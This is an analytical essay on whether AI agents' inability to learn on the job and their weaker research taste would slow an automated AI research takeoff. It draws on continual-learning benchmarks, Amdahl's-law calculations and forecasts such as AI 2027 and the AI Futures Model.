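Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that models cannot replace employees until they learn on the job. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these tasks moderately well from the start but never got better, whereas his human editors became very good because they noticed small things and worked out what his audience liked.

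Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched one. Each student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next. No student would learn to play this way, even with better instructions.

He did see models learn within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, the model began to suggest good ones, but it lost that understanding of his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

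In May 2026 Lee applied the argument to AI scientists. He gave ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012. It named him as the author but could not identify any specific clue. Models therefore have implicit knowledge, but Lee says they acquire nearly all of it in training. Human scientists keep forming hunches as they look at their results. When an agent hands its work to a fresh copy, the files it passes on don't include hunches it can't put into words.

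Lee compares this to hiring a different temporary worker every week, each with good general training and a full set of notes. That would work for a receptionist but not for a job that takes months to learn. As an intern at Google in 2010, he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

He anticipates the reply that a model can read in seconds what takes a person hours, and accepts that thousands of quick handoffs might solve fairly hard problems. He doesn't consider that a new copy of the agent could form the same hunch again if it received the original results instead of a summary. Whether this is practical depends on how much text a model can read and use at once.

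### Long contexts, notes and retraining

Leading models usually accept at most a million tokens, which would hold about 150 working days of one researcher's writing at 5,000 words a day. The logs of an agent's own experiments would fill that space much sooner.

Models also use very long texts less reliably. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on a test in which a model must find the right one of eight similar items in a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 73.8% on conversations up to twice as long. GPT-5.5 had scored 81.5% and 74.0%, so the newer model improved only on the shorter conversations.

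Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared several ways of keeping experience. In one task, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns had cryptic names. An agent that remembered what the names meant needed fewer searches for later questions. They compared each agent with a copy of itself that started every question afresh:

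gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

An agent that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The results below are averages over six tasks, which also included forecasting sales and playing poker.

| Model | Full history | Notepad kept by the model | Automatic memory | Playbook updated after each question |
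| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, keeping the full history worked at least as well as any more elaborate method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the notepad, but by less than the margin of error. The best agent still achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement.

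The tables in the database task were renamed halfway through, so the agents had to discard part of what they had learned. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to wrong early beliefs, even after feedback contradicted them. An agent with this habit could be a liability in a lab that has just replaced its model design.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 chains of five professional assignments, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. In one chain, an agent listed the bug fixes missing from an old chip design and later had to use that list to adapt the fixes. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the chains. Agents that failed an assignment could find out roughly what kind of requirement they had missed and retry once, which raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

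These results are only a rough measure of learning. Failing one assignment counted as failing all the later ones in the chain, and some second attempts may have succeeded by luck. The results also lack a comparison with agents whose memories had been wiped.

Agents that can run many experiments may not need much memory. In one series, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes for each task. Retained experience improved the final result less as the time increased, presumably because the copy that started without it had time to catch up. A lab can make very few attempts at its largest training run, so remembered experience should help more there than in any of these tests.

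So the tests mostly support Patel and Lee's view of models whose parameters stay fixed. They don't show what happens if a lab retrains its models often, because none of them covered that case.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. For a lab, this would mean turning its researchers' corrections into training data, so that every copy of the next model starts with the lesson. One reader of Lee's essay commented that a model will do no better than your written instructions unless your task is included in the next model's training. A frontier lab can arrange that, unlike most employers.

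OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. If a lab trained on its researchers' corrections every four months, the average delay before a correction was used would be about two months, plus the time needed for training. A person can apply a correction the next morning, but takes years to become a senior researcher and can't copy that expertise into anyone else.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that training models on each skill in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AI able to do most human work is not imminent if they won't. Frequent retraining falls between these two cases, because a model that doesn't learn during a session with a researcher could still benefit from that session when it is retrained a few months later.

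The closest public evidence is Google's customised model, which trained partly on employees' past exchanges with AI tools and then needed fewer rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3% on OpenAI's internal test of debugging research problems, up from 50.0% for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI hasn't said whether researchers' corrections contributed to the improvement. Neither result shows that retraining can pass on research taste. *TASTE* reported mixed results from using examples of researchers' preferences.

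Some researchers want models whose parameters change continuously as they work. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build such systems. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that networks' tendency to lose old skills as they learn new ones is "totally curable". If he is right, agents could learn from a correction the same day. Google's difficulties with forgetting suggest this will be hard in a large language model.

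### Who will teach the agents?

Apprentices need experts to learn from, and researchers became experts by doing much of the work that they now give to agents. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months. In another quote, an employee describes days when everything breaks and they have no idea what they have been working on. Staff used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script. One employee calls each request that now goes to Claude instead "a lost bid for human collaboration".

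Human expertise still makes agents more useful. In the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often and got more work out of Claude per instruction. On coding tasks, though, people in every major occupation succeeded almost as often as software engineers. Researchers may therefore lose little if they stop writing code, as long as they still understand the problem. But they often come to understand it through debugging. The Hugging Face team, for example, recognised one fault in SmolLM3 because it had struggled with a similar one years earlier.

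Delegation could also give researchers more practice at judgement. OpenAI reports that its researchers who run experiments ran a record number per person in August 2026, though the company also had more computing power than before. Someone who chooses twenty experiments a month gets more feedback on their choices than someone who spends the month fixing one. But they may learn less from each experiment, particularly if an agent also interprets the results.

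The records agents would learn from may get worse too. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, faster than people could comfortably review it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes. If staff come to rely on that reviewer, a model trained on accepted code will increasingly learn Claude's judgement instead of theirs. And when researchers stop asking questions in a help channel, experienced colleagues stop writing answers there.

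How much this matters depends on how long automation takes. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers with excellent judgement, 10% leave every year, and nobody new reaches their level. After t years, the number left is:

100 × 0.9ᵗ

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it published its figures. About 85 of the 100 researchers would still be at the lab then. After five years 59 would remain, and after ten years 35. The loss would be small if agents learned quickly, but severe if they needed a decade of teaching. The researchers who stayed would also get out of practice, and much of their experience would be with designs the lab no longer used.

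A lab could protect itself by having junior researchers run some projects without agents and asking senior researchers to explain their decisions when they overrule an agent. Both would take time from people whose main job is to keep the lab ahead of its rivals.

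## How much would the gap delay an intelligence explosion?

While agents are still learning from researchers, a lab can reserve its researchers for the work that needs them and automate the rest. The delay depends on how much of the work needs researchers and for how long.

### The share that stays human

Suppose people do a share h of the research at their old speed, and agents do the rest s times faster. Work that used to take a year now takes h + (1 − h)/s years, so:

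overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If humans must still do 10% of the work (h) and agents do the rest 10 times faster (s), a year's work takes 0.19 years, a speed-up of about 5.3. Faster agents would raise the speed-up, but Amdahl's law limits it to tenfold. At that limit, researchers who used to spend a tenth of their time choosing experiments could spend all of it doing so, and choose ten times as many.

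| Share that stays human | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 3% | 7.9 | 25 | 33 |

If humans still have to do a small share of the research, that share limits how fast progress can become, but it delays any particular result only slightly. If humans must do a tenth of a two-year research programme, their part takes 2.4 months however fast the agents are.

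Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of research work, and argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste. If humans kept doing 5% of the work at their current speed, automating the rest could make research at most 20 times faster. The pace would then level off unless the human share kept shrinking.

The share can also grow, as it did when Anthropic's staff had more code than they could review. Anthropic calculated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People or other checks would have to catch the rest.

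In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Research staff estimated in March that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain, and it wrote in April's system card for Mythos Preview that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace. If agents had made their part of the process eight times faster but the whole less than twice as fast, more than 43% of the process would still run at its old speed. Some of that would be people making decisions and some would be experiments waiting for chips, so the figure doesn't measure missing know-how.

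### How long the gap lasts

If a model's research taste doubles every d months, it makes up a G-fold deficit in d × log₂G months. A fourfold deficit takes two doublings, which is 6 months if taste doubles every 3 months and 28 months if it doubles every 14.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured those fast and slow trends, and extending either would be unwise. The fast one covers less than a year, on small tasks with a clear score where the best models have already passed the experts. Models still lag in judgement that is harder to score, such as choosing between proposals, and nobody knows how quickly their performance there doubles. The slow trend has already failed to hold once, since progress on the same measure sped up after December 2025. Human researchers also did much of the work behind both trends, so progress could speed up or slow down as agents take over.

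The delay would be shorter than the time needed to close the gap, because research continues in the meantime. If agents need four times as much experiment compute as experts for each result, the lab is in the same position as one with expert agents and a quarter of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, guessed that frontier researchers would progress 40% as fast with a tenth of their compute. On the same curve, a quarter of the compute gives 58% of the speed:

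0.4 raised to the power log₁₀4 = 0.58

Some forecasters instead measure research taste by how much progress each experiment yields. By that measure, agents with a fourfold deficit in taste make progress at a quarter of the speed. The table shows how far a lab would fall behind one whose agents had expert taste from the start, if its own agents' taste improved steadily and nobody helped them.

| Meaning of a fourfold deficit | Speed at the start | Delay if taste doubles every 3 months | Delay if it doubles every 14 months |
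| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each result takes four times the compute | 58% | 1.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Each experiment yields a quarter of the progress | 25% | 2.8 months | 13 months |

These are illustrations, and they cover only research taste. A lab could also have people choose the experiments until the agents caught up, and would do so whenever that was faster.

### Research taste in takeoff forecasts

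Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. They imagined that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and does the coding in AI research far faster than the best engineer, while people still choose most of the experiments. The next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", also matches the best person at choosing experiments. The difference between these two milestones is roughly the gap in research taste.

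For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI or extra training compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software progress.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of no gap) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
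| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a constant speed-up of 5 and about two months at 25. In the simulation, the speed-up rose gradually from 5 to 25, and the median was about four months.

The four-year estimate combines three guesses about why a superhuman coder might lack research taste. The coder might need new training environments, which would take people about two years to build. It might also need much more compute to train in those environments, which would bring the total to about five years. Or it might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from fewer examples, which would also take about five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that research judgement is hard to train because there is rarely a reliable right answer.

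They expected coding to become about 100 times faster but overall progress only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and need people to interpret them. In the formula above, this corresponds to about 19% of the process staying at its old speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had thin evidence on the value of taste. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which they attributed a factor of 3.25 to choosing experiments. They also assumed that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people, based on an unmeasured impression that returns don't diminish sharply at the top of the human range.

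In December 2025 their organisation replaced the forecast with the model described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Two equations form its core:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, or how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of compute. Throughput depends on experiment compute and coding labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, so a fourfold deficit is slightly larger than the difference between them.

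If compute and coding stay fixed, and taste grows in proportion to S^m as the models improve, then the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

It occurs in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the AI speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves, while in the earlier forecast each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take 32 months in the median case and 15 months in the earlier forecast. Under the earlier forecast, an endless series of doublings would take 20 months, so only the limits of intelligence would end it.

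The revision came mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. If taste depends on records that models can't access, it could improve more slowly than those other skills did.

The model has no separate term for missing data. Eli Lifland moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might be a bottleneck. But he still thought a fast takeoff was more likely than not. He put the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of automated coding at 60%, compared with 43% in the model, partly because AI would also speed up hardware and the wider economy.

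METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate taste from engineering. It criticizes the AI Futures Model because one uncertain parameter, which governs how quickly AI becomes able to do longer tasks, could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Models this sensitive are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting dates.

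### Would chips run out first?

Many researchers expect experiment compute to be a tighter limit than know-how. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

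The copies had the same skills as the people they replaced, so they also had all of those people's know-how. Even so, the researchers expected AI progress to go only about 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace | Time in the scenario | Speed-up | Effect of better-designed experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
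| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 | 15% faster |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | Less than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | 2 to 4 times faster |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 | 2 to 5 times faster |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 | 10% to 15% faster |

The fourth researcher expected the first three years of progress to go ten times faster, and the speed-up to shrink after that as the easy gains ran out. The first and fifth expected larger speed-ups over longer periods.

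The last column comes closest to measuring the value of taste, and the researchers disagreed widely about it. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a lab that ran more of those would gain a lot.

The five respondents were a small, biased sample drawn from Forethought's own contacts, and they were guessing about a situation nobody has seen. They also answered before agents could do much research. Still, if 900 times the labour with all its know-how intact brings a speed-up of only about five times, a lab whose agents lack some know-how has less to lose than you would expect from the 900-fold increase in labour.

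### Better taste saves compute

Poor research taste slows a lab more when compute is scarce. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that training runs are expensive, so researchers can test only some of their ideas. Each bad idea they choose takes the place of a better one, whereas a lab with unlimited chips could try everything and would lose little from poor taste.

A shortage of chips therefore makes know-how more valuable. Agents could learn to stop hopeless runs early, catch bugs before launch and pick the smallest model that will give a clear answer. If that halves the compute they need per result, the lab gains as much as if it had doubled its experiment chips. Evidence that labs are short of compute does not show that missing know-how is harmless.

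*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports part of each view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So the frontier can advance without ever-larger training runs, and realistic trials may need less compute than if every final run took 10²⁶ operations. But labs need chips to find better algorithms, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

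Much of this progress may have come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The largest of these models used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the balance might differ at larger scales. If the same is true at frontier labs, much of the valuable know-how is about how to select and filter text, which is poorly described in papers. Agents can test a lot of this know-how with little compute.

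Some techniques become valuable only when a lab trains bigger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the efficiency gain from the Transformer at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. During an intelligence explosion driven by software, training compute would grow slowly compared with the pace of algorithmic improvement. Labs would get less from such techniques than they have recently, and learn less about which ones work better in bigger models.

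*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵, the new methods match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain without extra compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the real difference is small, because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

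### What could make the gap last

New methods bring new know-how. Suppose each generation of models takes nine months of research, which AI can speed up, and three months of large training runs that show what breaks. If the research time halves with each generation, successive generations take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and 4.1 months. Progress still accelerates, as Forethought argues it would with a similar delay at every step. But a generation can't take less than three months unless the large runs also get shorter or the agents learn to do without some of them.

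New methods also make part of the experts' knowledge obsolete. A researcher who remembers ten years of failed runs has less of an advantage over a model when the lab switches to a design that neither has seen. The lab would need time to learn about the new design even with human researchers, so only the extra time agents need counts as a delay from missing know-how.

A more stubborn problem is that the slowest part of the work ends up taking most of the time. If a lab makes four fifths of its research 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research goes 4.8 times as fast, and the unchanged fifth then takes up 96% of the time. That fifth would probably include the least documented work, because tasks with plenty of examples are easier to automate. But the lab would have strong reasons to concentrate its people, chips and agents on that fifth.

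### What could close it quickly

A lab can pass what one copy of a model learns to all the other copies, while what a human researcher learns reaches a few colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that a leading lab could run 200,000 automated researchers in 2027. If one in a thousand learned something useful each day, every copy could have 200 new lessons the next morning.

The real number would be much lower because many copies would learn the same thing, written notes would lose some of what they learned, and retraining could take months. Having more copies watch a large training run also wouldn't provide experience of more runs. Copies share blind spots too, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimate of the speed-up from superhuman researchers by 5% to 75% to account for this.

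Daniel Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks the large number of deployed agents could make up for slow learning. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he wrote that experience from all of these agents might compensate for models needing many examples to learn. He also suggested that large shared files and regular updates to the models' parameters might compensate for the lack of continual learning.

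Anthropic expects a short delay mainly because most progress is incremental and new paradigms arrive years apart. If a new design arrived every five years and models took 28 months to catch up with the experts each time, they would match the experts slightly more than half of the time. If they caught up in six months, they would match them 90% of the time. However, an intelligence explosion would bring new designs sooner. If research went ten times as fast, a new design would arrive every six months, and the models would have to learn faster too. The argument therefore works best for the early stages of an explosion.

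Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. This is plausible, but models could learn about jokes from public text.

### What each side would expect over the next year

Missing know-how has not visibly slowed progress so far. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI data on how well the company's models, before post-training, predict text from its codebase. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This trend alone can't show whether the cause was AI research help, larger training runs or better data. People were still directing the research.

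Most forecasts for full automation extend more than a year ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028. But the competing views imply different results as early as 2027.

| What to watch | Missing know-how is the main limit | Experiment compute is the main limit | Neither limit lasts long |
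| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement with no clear score | Improves slowly, except in models with access to lab records | Improves, but research speeds up little | Reaches expert level within months |
| Help for agents on a hard project | Advice and records help more than extra chips | Extra chips help more than advice | Agents need little advice and do more with the same chips |
| Researchers' corrections | Stay common, mostly about what to try | Become rare, while queues for chips grow | Become rare, and results keep coming faster |
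| Software progress | Levels off as agents take over routine work | Rises and falls with experiment compute | Accelerates even if compute grows slowly |

Comparing expert advice with extra compute would be the most direct test. A lab could give three groups of identical agents the same problem. One group would get extra compute for experiments, another would get an experienced researcher's help, and the third would get neither. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show how much the compute and the advice each added.

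Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives outsiders figures to track on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. If AI's share rises but overall progress does not speed up, something else is holding research back, and the compute figures may help show whether it is a shortage of chips.

Independent evaluators can see more but may not be free to publish it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. If that is right, at least some of what rivals lack is easy to write down.
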